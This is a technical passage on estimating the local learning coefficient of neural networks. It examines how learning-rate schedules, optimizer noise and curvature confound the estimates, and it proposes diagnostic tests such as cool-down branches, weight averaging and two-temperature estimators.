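In the fourth stage, the model completed its induction circuit, a pair of attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The model's loss fell by 0.40, but the average sampled loss stayed about the same. The circuit depends on heads in two layers working together, so the sampler's noise may have been enough to break it. As in the early stages of the regression transformer, the rise in $\hat\lambda$ is about $n\beta$ times the fall in the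 model's loss.

The third stage is the hardest to interpret because the LLC estimate changed so little, falling by 1.57. This fall reflects a small difference between two larger drops, 0.25 in the sampled loss and 0.18 in the checkpoint loss. Heads that attend to the previous token were forming during this stage, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may be related to interactions between heads.

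For an offset to produce this fall, the excess loss would have to rise by 0.072 in 2,000 steps while the total loss was falling. Applying the slope that Liu and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small to a learning rate of 0.001 gives a total excess of about 0.11. This is a rough guide, since the two models and their batch sizes differ. Under Adam, the excess grows as the square root of the gradient-noise variance, so the variance would have to almost triple within the stage. That is possible while a network is reorganizing, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

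A change in curvature could produce the fall much more easily. At these sampler settings, any direction with curvature well below 4.6 contributes to the estimate in proportion to its curvature. The fall of 1.57 is about 3% of the 48.9 that the estimate gained in the first two stages. A similarly small reduction in curvature would be enough to cause it, even if $\lambda$ stayed the same or rose slightly.

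Random error is a less likely explanation. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their training runs. They also saw the estimated LLC fall in a one-layer model between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in the loss, though they didn't investigate it closely.

The optimizer's behavior can change even when the learning rate is constant. AdamW divides each step by a running average of gradient size over about the last 1,000 steps, which is as long as the first stage. If the typical gradient halves, the optimizer's response to a gradient of a given size doubles, and the learning-rate schedule doesn't show this change. Weight decay acts more slowly. With a strength of 0.05, it needs about 20,000 steps to take full effect, so any offset it causes would appear mainly in the last two stages. The estimates were also noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues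 draw no conclusions from the fifth stage.

The language model's LLC estimate fell at a constant learning rate, so the estimate can fall without a schedule. But the one clear fall was 36 times smaller than the regression transformer's, so it doesn't show that a fall as large as 56 would also happen at a constant rate.

### Changing the learning rate partway through a run

Networks from separate runs may have reached different solutions, so it is more direct to take one network and change how it trains from that point on. Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) did this in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, while comparing SGD with natural gradient descent (NGD) on small image classifiers.

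Natural gradient descent (NGD) multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is close to the Hessian near a good minimum, so it takes small steps in sharply curved directions and large steps in flat ones. Across a range of network sizes, networks trained with NGD had higher LLC estimates and higher Hessian traces than networks trained with SGD.

The offset should have had the opposite effect. If NGD divides each step by the curvature $h$, repeating the earlier calculation gives an excess loss of about

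$$\frac{\eta C}{4bh}$$

in each direction, where SGD gives $\eta C/(4b)$. At the same learning rate, NGD therefore sits higher above the minimum in every direction with curvature below 1, and its estimates should be lower.

An explanation based on curvature fits the result better. At a learning rate of 0.01, full-batch gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 200. Full-batch NGD has no such limit, because after the division every direction behaves as if its curvature were 1. It can therefore settle in much sharper regions, where a sampler with fixed settings would return a higher estimate. In practice, Saghir and colleagues smooth the Fisher matrix before inverting it, which makes NGD somewhat more like SGD. Against this explanation, the Hessian trace kept falling after the estimates had levelled off, so the estimates were not simply following the trace.

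In a further experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until the loss had passed its initial sharp drop and the LLC estimate had stabilized, then continued training from the same weights with each optimizer. The estimate often rose after the switch to NGD. The direction of the learning rate's effect depends on the optimizer. A higher learning rate for NGD made the estimate rise faster and level off at a higher value, whereas a higher learning rate for SGD lowered the estimate in the ResNet18 experiments.

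Saghir and colleagues also raised the learning rate of SGD from 0.0001 to 0.01 partway through a run, to check whether larger steps alone could cause the rise. The training and validation losses fell sharply, but the estimate did not rise. They take this as evidence that NGD itself, not its step size, leads to less degenerate solutions.

The result is harder to interpret as a test of the learning rate. The loss fell sharply after the hundredfold increase, whereas it should have risen if the network had been near a minimum, so the network still had a lot to learn. At the new rate, one pass through the data covered as much intrinsic time as 100 passes had before. The experiment therefore combined a large increase in noise, which should lower the estimate, with a lot of new learning, which might raise it.

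Under the split used above, a lower checkpoint loss raises the estimate unless the sampled loss falls by at least as much. Since the estimate didn't rise, the sampled loss must have fallen about as much as the checkpoint loss. What the network learned after the change was therefore robust to the sampler's noise, unlike the in-context learning of the regression transformer.

We can't work out how much the extra noise contributed, because the paper doesn't list the sampler's step size, localization strength or chain length. It also gives the usual inverse temperature as $\log n$, but the standard choice is $1/\log n$. With 60,000 training images and batches of 128, $n\beta$ would be about 5,500 under the standard choice and 26 under the batch-size rule. Raising the excess loss by 0.001 would lower the estimate by up to 5.5 in the first case, but by less than 0.03 in the second.

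## Tests that separate the solution from the optimizer's position

Readers can rarely tell from published numbers alone whether a change in $\hat\lambda$ came from a new solution, a shrinking offset or a change in curvature. A researcher who still has the checkpoints can find out more by changing the weights, the sampler or the loss one at a time.

### Cooling the checkpoint down

The most direct test is a cool-down branch, which involves copying the checkpoint together with the optimizer's state, training the copy on the same data mixture while its learning rate falls to near zero, and estimating the LLC again with the same sampler settings. The weights settle as the learning rate falls, which removes most of the offset that gradient noise had maintained. The offset caused by weight decay remains, as does any excess loss in directions too flat for the weights to settle in the time available.

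If the estimate rises, the offset is one possible cause, but the branch has also trained for longer and its curvature may have increased. The offset can account for a rise of at most $n\beta$ times the drop in loss, unless the loss at the underlying minimum went up.

Varying the length of the branch helps separate settling from further learning. A direction with curvature $h$ settles in about $1/(\eta h)$ steps, so the part of the rise due to settling should level off once the branch is much longer than that, while learning continues for as long as the weights move.

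A control branch sharpens the comparison. A linear cool-down of $T$ steps covers the same intrinsic time as $T/2$ steps at the full rate, so the control is a second copy that trains for $T/2$ steps at the full rate and then cools down in the same way. Both copies end with about the same remaining noise, so the difference between their estimates shows what the extra $T/2$ steps contributed.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, ran branches of this kind from a language model with 16.3 billion parameters, trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They trained two copies on another 400 billion tokens, one with a decaying learning rate and one without decay. They compared benchmark scores, not LLC estimates. Both copies also switched to a higher-quality dataset at the branching point, which a cool-down test should avoid because new data can change the solution.

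### Averaging recent weights instead

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints also reduces the noise without further training. If the checkpoints have independent offsets around the same minimum, averaging $K$ of them divides the expected excess loss by $K$. The checkpoints need to be several times $1/(\eta h)$ steps apart for their offsets to be independent.

Tian and colleagues show why averaging checkpoints resembles decaying the learning rate. Each checkpoint equals the earliest one plus all the updates since, so an average gives early updates more weight than late ones. In an equal average of four checkpoints, the three successive sets of updates get weights of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, much like steps taken at a linearly falling learning rate.

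Averaging only partly resembles a real decay, because the optimizer computed all those updates at the high rate. In a real decay, it would have computed the later gradients at different weights, and the network might have moved into a sharper region or learned something new. So if averaging raises the estimate as much as a cool-down does, the offset is the likely cause. If only the cool-down raises it, a move to a sharper region or new learning is more likely.

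Evidence on how well averaging imitates decay is mixed. *Through the River* (2025) describes work in which a constant rate with averaging matched decaying schedules, and explains this with the valley picture, in which averaging cancels the oscillation between the steep sides. The merged model of Tian and colleagues beat the decayed one, with an average benchmark score of 63.95 against 62.67. But in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), replacing decay entirely with averaging consistently gave worse results, despite heavy tuning. Averaging also helped less in runs whose rate had decayed to zero, as we would expect if both methods remove the same noise.

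The main risk of averaging checkpoints is that the average lags behind the latest weights, which matters if training is still making progress. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) separates lag from noise on a quadratic loss and measures their combined effect in small language models. When the learning rate fell to 5% of its peak, a full average of recent checkpoints was worse than the final weights by 0.0007 bits per byte of text. Moving only 40% of the way from the final weights to the average improved on the final weights by 0.0008 bits per byte.

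Ending runs at 15% of the peak learning rate made the final weights worse by 0.0038 bits per byte but improved the partly averaged model. Much of the loss that the higher final rate added was therefore noise that averaging could remove.

For an LLC test, it makes sense to measure the loss at the averaged weights before running the sampler. If that loss is higher than the latest checkpoint's, the average's lag has raised the loss more than removing noise has lowered it, and a shorter window or a partial average is a better choice. The test works best in the constant-learning-rate phase, where noise is high and progress is slow.

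### Two temperatures and no baseline

Other tests keep the checkpoint and change the loss that the estimator subtracts. Cai trained five small networks on handwritten digits and ran the sampler at epochs 1, 40 and 100, with $n\beta$ at 10,000. The average estimate rose from −3,161 to 253 and then 373 when the estimator subtracted the checkpoint's loss, but fell from 235 to 117 and then 91 when it subtracted the lowest loss that the same chains visited.

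Watanabe proposed an estimator that needs no baseline. Run the sampler at two inverse temperatures, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and calculate

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}_1[nL_n]-\mathbb{E}_2[nL_n]}{1/\beta_1-1/\beta_2}.$$

At each temperature, the average is $n$ times the loss at the minimum, plus about $\lambda/\beta$. The loss at the minimum cancels in the subtraction, and the checkpoint's loss never appears. Watanabe proved that the result converges to $\lambda$ if both inverse temperatures are fixed multiples of $1/\log n$. As with the standard estimator, the proof doesn't cover a sampler tied to a checkpoint, and the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Going from a million examples to a trillion therefore reduces the error by less than a third.

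Several temperatures are better than two. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) plots the average of $nL_n$ against $1/\beta$ and takes the slope of the fitted line as $\lambda$. The line's intercept estimates $n$ times the loss at the minimum, so dividing it by $n$ and subtracting the result from the checkpoint's loss gives an estimate of the excess loss. If the points don't lie on a line, the sampler is probably not in the range where the theory applies.

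### What localization leaves behind

We can check the two-temperature estimator on the quadratic model. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the values of $x = n\beta h/(n\beta h+\gamma)$ at the two temperatures, with the same $\gamma$ for both. A direction with offset $u$ then contributes

$$\tfrac12 x_1x_2\left[1+\gamma u^2(2-x_1-x_2)\right].$$

With weak localization, this estimate is $\tfrac12$ whatever the offset. With stronger localization, the offset raises the estimate because the chain with more weight on the loss gets closer to the minimum. The table compares the two estimators for an offset with $su^2 = 0.4$ and two temperatures close together, where $s = n\beta h$ as before.

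| $x$ | Standard, at the minimum | Standard, at the offset | Two-temperature, at the minimum | Two-temperature, at the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.037 |

The upward error is at most about 30% of $n\beta$ times the excess loss, whereas the standard estimator can be too low by the full amount. But under strong localization the error can be several times larger than the correct contribution. This estimator is also more sensitive to curvature. At the minimum, doubling the curvature of a flat direction roughly quadruples its contribution, whereas the contribution to the standard estimator doubles.

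The standard and two-temperature estimates err in opposite directions, so comparing them helps distinguish a change in the offset from a change in the solution. If only the offset shrinks during decay, the standard estimate rises while the two-temperature estimate stays the same or falls. If curvature or $\lambda$ increases, both rise.

### Choosing the gap between temperatures

Two temperatures that are close together give a noisy estimate, because the formula divides one small difference by another. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019), whose title uses another name for learning coefficients, reports 1,000 simulations on a mixture of two Gaussians whose true coefficient is 0.75. With 1,000 data points and a 10% gap in the inverse temperature $\beta$, the average estimate was 0.80 but the standard deviation was 0.89. Doubling $\beta$ instead of raising it by 10% reduced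 the standard deviation to 0.14. A shortcut that reweights the samples from one chain to imitate the other was badly biased, with averages of 1.43 and 1.03 for the same two gaps.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, tested wider gaps between inverse temperatures on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, where the coefficient is also 0.75. Raising the ratio of inverse temperatures from 1.5 to 5 reduced the variance from 0.053 to 0.0075. At a ratio of 1,000, the variance hardly improved, while the bias grew from 0.02 to 0.06. A ratio between 3 and 5 seems a reasonable starting point, though neither experiment involved a neural network.

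Takio and Suzuki also propose replacing one of the two averages with the loss of predictions averaged over the posterior, which gave the lowest variance of all. This method requires samples at $\beta = 1$. In the ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues, using $\beta = 1$ would raise $n\beta$ from about 4,600 to 50,000, and the sampler's steps would have to shrink by a factor of about 11.

### The variance estimator on real networks

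As the two temperatures approach each other, the two-temperature formula becomes $(n\beta)^2$ times the variance of the sampled loss. Imai proved that this estimator also converges to $\lambda$. It needs only one chain, and in the Gaussian simulations it averaged 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

Minibatch noise is a bigger problem here because, although it averages out of a mean, it adds to a variance, which the estimator multiplies by $(n\beta)^2$. Cai corrects for this by evaluating each sampled network on 512 separate batches of 64 images and subtracting the variance that the batches cause. Even after averaging over the batches, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five networks, while the corrected estimate rose in all five.

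Steps that are too large also distort the variance estimate more than the standard estimate. At the minimum of the quadratic model, if they inflate the standard estimate by a factor c, they inflate the variance estimate by c².

Early in training, between epochs 1 and 40, Cai's standard estimate rose from −3,161 to 253 while the corrected variance estimate fell from 1,385 to 180, as expected if the slope was shrinking. At epoch 1, the sampled networks' average loss was about 0.32 below the checkpoint's loss of 0.79, so the sampler was still training the network.

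Both estimates rose between epochs 40 and 100, with the variance estimate going from 180 to 228. In the quadratic model, a shrinking offset can't raise both estimates by itself, so the curvature or the solution must have changed as well. The localization may also have changed, because Cai scales its width with the size of the checkpoint's weights.

### Changing only the injected noise

A small change to the two-temperature test removes the bias caused by localization, at least in the quadratic model. The modified test changes only the variance of the injected noise and keeps the sampler's gradient step and its pull towards the checkpoint fixed. In the SGLD formula, halving the noise variance this way means doubling both $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ and halving $\epsilon$.

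Two chains that start at the checkpoint then follow the same average path, whatever the offset. The noise adds loss on top of that path in proportion to its variance. The simplest version switches the injected noise off in one chain and uses that quiet chain's loss as the baseline:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w_{\text{noisy}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w_{\text{quiet}})\big]\Big).$$

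For a quadratic loss, this gives the same value as the standard estimator would at the minimum, which is $\tfrac12x$ per direction for a long chain. The cancellation holds at any chain length, and the extra loss from minibatch noise also cancels. The result still depends on curvature.

This is only a proposal so far. It should work if the noisy chain stays in the region where the loss is roughly quadratic. It would probably fail at the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their regression transformer, where the sampler's noise seems to have destroyed much of what the network had learned. The noisy chain would no longer follow the quiet chain's path.

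### Sweeping the sampler settings

Sweeps repeat the ordinary estimator at several values of $n\beta$, $\gamma$ or chain length. With weak localization and a long chain, $\hat\lambda$ should fall linearly with $n\beta$, with a slope of minus the excess loss. A cool-down branch provides an independent check, because its loss should drop by about the excess loss.

Curvature has the opposite effect. As $n\beta$ increases, the contribution of each flat direction gets closer to its full $\tfrac12$, so the estimate rises and then levels off. When two checkpoints give different estimates, the gap between the estimates is the most informative quantity.

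| Change to the sampler | Gap from a changed solution | Gap from an offset | Gap from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $n\beta$ | Levels off at the difference in $\lambda$ | Grows in proportion to $n\beta$ | Shrinks towards zero |
| Lower $\gamma$ | Levels off | Levels off | Shrinks towards zero |
| Lengthen the chain | Levels off | Levels off | Shrinks towards zero |

These predictions apply once the sampler has relaxed most of the directions that matter. If localization still dominates, a gap caused by curvature also grows, in proportion to $n\beta$, and a gap caused by an offset grows as $(n\beta)^2$. A short sweep at strong localization could therefore be misleading.

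Each sweep also has practical limits. Raising $n\beta$ requires a smaller $\epsilon$ to keep the steps stable. Lowering $n\beta$ makes the sampler more likely to cross into another basin, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns, and so does lowering $\gamma$. If *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* is right that a higher $\beta$ brings in finer patterns, a gap between two solutions may also keep changing with $n\beta$ for reasons unrelated to an offset. But that gap need not grow linearly or by an amount that matches the loss drop in a cool-down branch.

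Cai ran a localization sweep on the digit networks, widening the region the sampler explores by a factor of eight, which lowers $\gamma$ by a factor of 64. The rise in the standard estimate from epoch 40 to epoch 100 grew at every step of the sweep, from 48 to 121, 261 and 417. All three explanations allow for this growth while localization is strong. The rise had not levelled off or begun to shrink, so the sweep stopped before the range where the explanations differ.

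Even a clear plateau can give the wrong value. Cai also tested the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, where $\lambda = \tfrac12$, using the exact loss at the minimum as the baseline. The estimate stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 while the width of the region varied by a factor of 50. It was too low because the volume formula contains a logarithm when $m = 2$, and the logarithm's effect on the estimate shrinks very slowly as $n\beta$ grows.

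### A loss measured against the checkpoint's own outputs

Another way to remove the offset is to change the loss so that every checkpoint is a minimum. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposed a behavioral loss, which compares a network's outputs with those of the checkpoint instead of the correct answers. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, use the squared-error version:

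$$L_{\text{beh}}(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert f_w(x_i)-f_{w^*}(x_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $f_w(x_i)$ is the output for input $x_i$. For a language model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions would play the same role. The loss is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so the checkpoint is always a global minimum. Putting $L_{\text{beh}}$ into both the sampler and the estimator removes the offset completely, including the part from weight decay and from patterns that the network has not yet learned. Estimates still depend on curvature.

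But using the behavioral loss changes what the estimate measures. The ordinary LLC treats two networks as equivalent if they have the same training loss, whereas the behavioral loss compares a network's outputs with the checkpoint's. Suppose that changing some weights improves the predictions for French text and worsens them for German by the same amount. The training loss is flat along that direction, but the behavioral loss is not. The checkpoint's outputs also include the effects of its random fluctuations, so the behavioral loss penalizes removing them. If the ordinary estimate rises during learning-rate decay while the behavioral estimate stays flat, the natural explanation is the checkpoint's offset from the solution. If both rise, something besides the offset must contribute to the increase.

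Matveev and colleagues counted how many of the steepest directions of the behavioral loss they needed to recover a trained network's performance. In networks that learned to imitate a teacher network, each added neuron required 10.8 more directions until the student was as wide as the teacher, and only 1.7 after that. This suggests that the behavioral loss can detect degeneracy that a parameter count misses. They did not estimate LLCs or vary the learning-rate schedule.

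### The local-volume method

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also measure change from the checkpoint's own outputs, but they estimate a volume instead of an exponent. They pick a random direction from the checkpoint and search for the distance $r$ at which the KL divergence reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. For a network with $N$ weights, the volume of the region within this cutoff is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over all directions.

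Because $N$ is so large, a few unusually long directions dominate the average, and random sampling almost never finds them, so the estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by using Adam's running averages of squared gradients to favor flatter directions. They also weight the volume by the initialization distribution, since some regions would otherwise have infinite volume.

The method takes little compute. It usually runs a short search in each of 100 directions, using only forward passes, and 20 text sequences were enough for the language model Pythia 31M. The estimated chance of drawing a network that behaves like the trained Pythia 31M from its initial distribution was about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The volume shrank quickly at first and then smoothly through the rest of training. In an image classifier, training the network to fail on a held-out set of images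 led to a smaller final volume, as expected for a network that generalizes worse.

Local volume can't replace the LLC in these tests, because it depends on curvature. Doubling every curvature in a network of 31 million weights would shrink an unweighted volume by a factor of about $10^{4{,}700{,}000}$ without changing the LLC, $\lambda$. Sharpening alone could therefore explain a drop in volume during learning-rate decay.

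Varying the cutoff $\delta$ doesn't recover the exponent either. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grew as $\delta^{N/2}$, as if no direction were degenerate. They suggest that the KL divergence or the weighting by the initial distribution is the cause, but the random directions alone may explain it. For example, the loss $w_1^2$ doesn't depend on $w_2$. Inside a square, the area with loss below $\delta$ is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. Yet along almost any line from the origin, the loss reaches $\delta$ at a distance proportional to $\sqrt\delta$. Squaring that distance gives an area proportional to $\delta$, as if the loss constrained both weights. The rest of the area lies along the rare lines close to the flat direction, which 100 random lines in millions of dimensions will miss.

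### What to report beside the estimate

Authors could make published curves much easier to interpret by reporting a few more numbers at each checkpoint: the learning rate, the checkpoint's loss, the average sampled loss, the length of the full-batch gradient and the Hessian trace. Readers could then use the two losses to split each change in the estimate as described for the regression transformer, and the gradient length and trace to check the slope at the start of the chain.

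The gradient is safer to use as a warning about the estimate than as a correction to it. Cai tried to subtract the gradient's effect from the variance estimator by removing the linear part of the loss along each chain. The rise after epoch 40 remained in only 3 of 20 combinations of network and localization width, and the corrected values varied enormously with the width. The quadratic model suggests that subtracting the full slope removes too much, because by the time the chain has settled, it has moved to a place where the slope is only $1-x$ times the slope at the checkpoint.

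### A worked diagnosis

Most of these tests have been only partly carried out on real networks. Researchers have run cool-down branches and weight averaging on large language models, but they did so to improve the models and did not estimate the LLC before and after. Cai's variance estimates and localization sweep come from small digit classifiers. The control branch with matched intrinsic time, the quiet-chain baseline and the comparison of gaps across sweeps are still proposals.

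An invented example shows how the tests could be used together. Suppose a network trained by plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 has $\hat\lambda = 90$ just before the learning rate decays and 108 just after. The sampler uses long chains with $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1,000. After decay, the loss is quadratic in 240 directions, each with curvature 9, so $\lambda = 120$ and each direction contributes 0.45 to $\hat\lambda$.

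Three different situations before the decay would all give an estimate of 90:

- **Changed solution:** the loss constrained only 200 directions, so $\lambda$ was 100.
- **Offset:** the loss constrained the same 240 directions, but the weights had an excess loss of 0.018, spread equally among them.
- **Curvature:** the loss constrained the same 240 directions, but each had a curvature of 3.

The table shows what each test would return at the checkpoint before decay. The last column shows the value after decay, which is the same in all three cases.

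| Test | Changed solution | Offset | Curvature | After decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard estimate | 90 | 90 | 90 | 108 |
| Average of ten independent checkpoints | 90 | 106 | 90 | 108 |
| Cool-down of 1,100 steps | 90 or more | 106 | 90 or more | 108 |
| Quiet-chain baseline | 90 | 108 | 90 | 108 |
| Behavioral loss (assuming equal curvature) | 90 | 108 | 90 | 108 |
| $n\beta$ raised to 10,000 | 99 | −63 | 116 | 119 |
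| $\gamma$ lowered to 100 | 99 | 100 | 116 | 119 |
| Squared gradient length | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Hessian trace | 1,800 | 2,160 | 720 | 2,160 |

Averaging is a good first test because it takes little compute. A result near 106 suggests an offset, which the quiet-chain baseline or the behavioral loss can confirm. If all three estimates stay near 90, the offset isn't responsible, and raising $n\beta$ helps distinguish a changed solution from changed curvature. The gap stays near 20 if the solution changed but shrinks to about 3 if only the curvature did. Lowering $\gamma$ is a poor test for the offset because an offset and a changed solution then give almost the same result.

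The cool-down is harder to interpret on its own, because a longer branch repeats more of the original decay and so can also reproduce a change in the solution or the curvature. A rise that is complete after 1,100 steps and matches the result of averaging suggests settling, while one that keeps growing with the length of the branch suggests another cause.

Real decays will probably mix all three. If the quiet-chain baseline gave 99 before decay instead of 90 or 108, the offset would account for half of the rise of 18. It would then be better to use that baseline throughout the $n\beta$ sweep as well, because the offset's growing effect would otherwise hide the rest of the rise.

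No sweep can fully separate a changed solution from a change in curvature. If 40 of the 240 directions had a curvature of 0.001 before decay and 9 after it, $\lambda$ would be 120 throughout, but every estimate would be within 1 of the corresponding value in the table's changed-solution column. Telling the two cases apart would require a ratio $n\beta/\gamma$ well above 1,000 and chains long enough to explore such flat directions.
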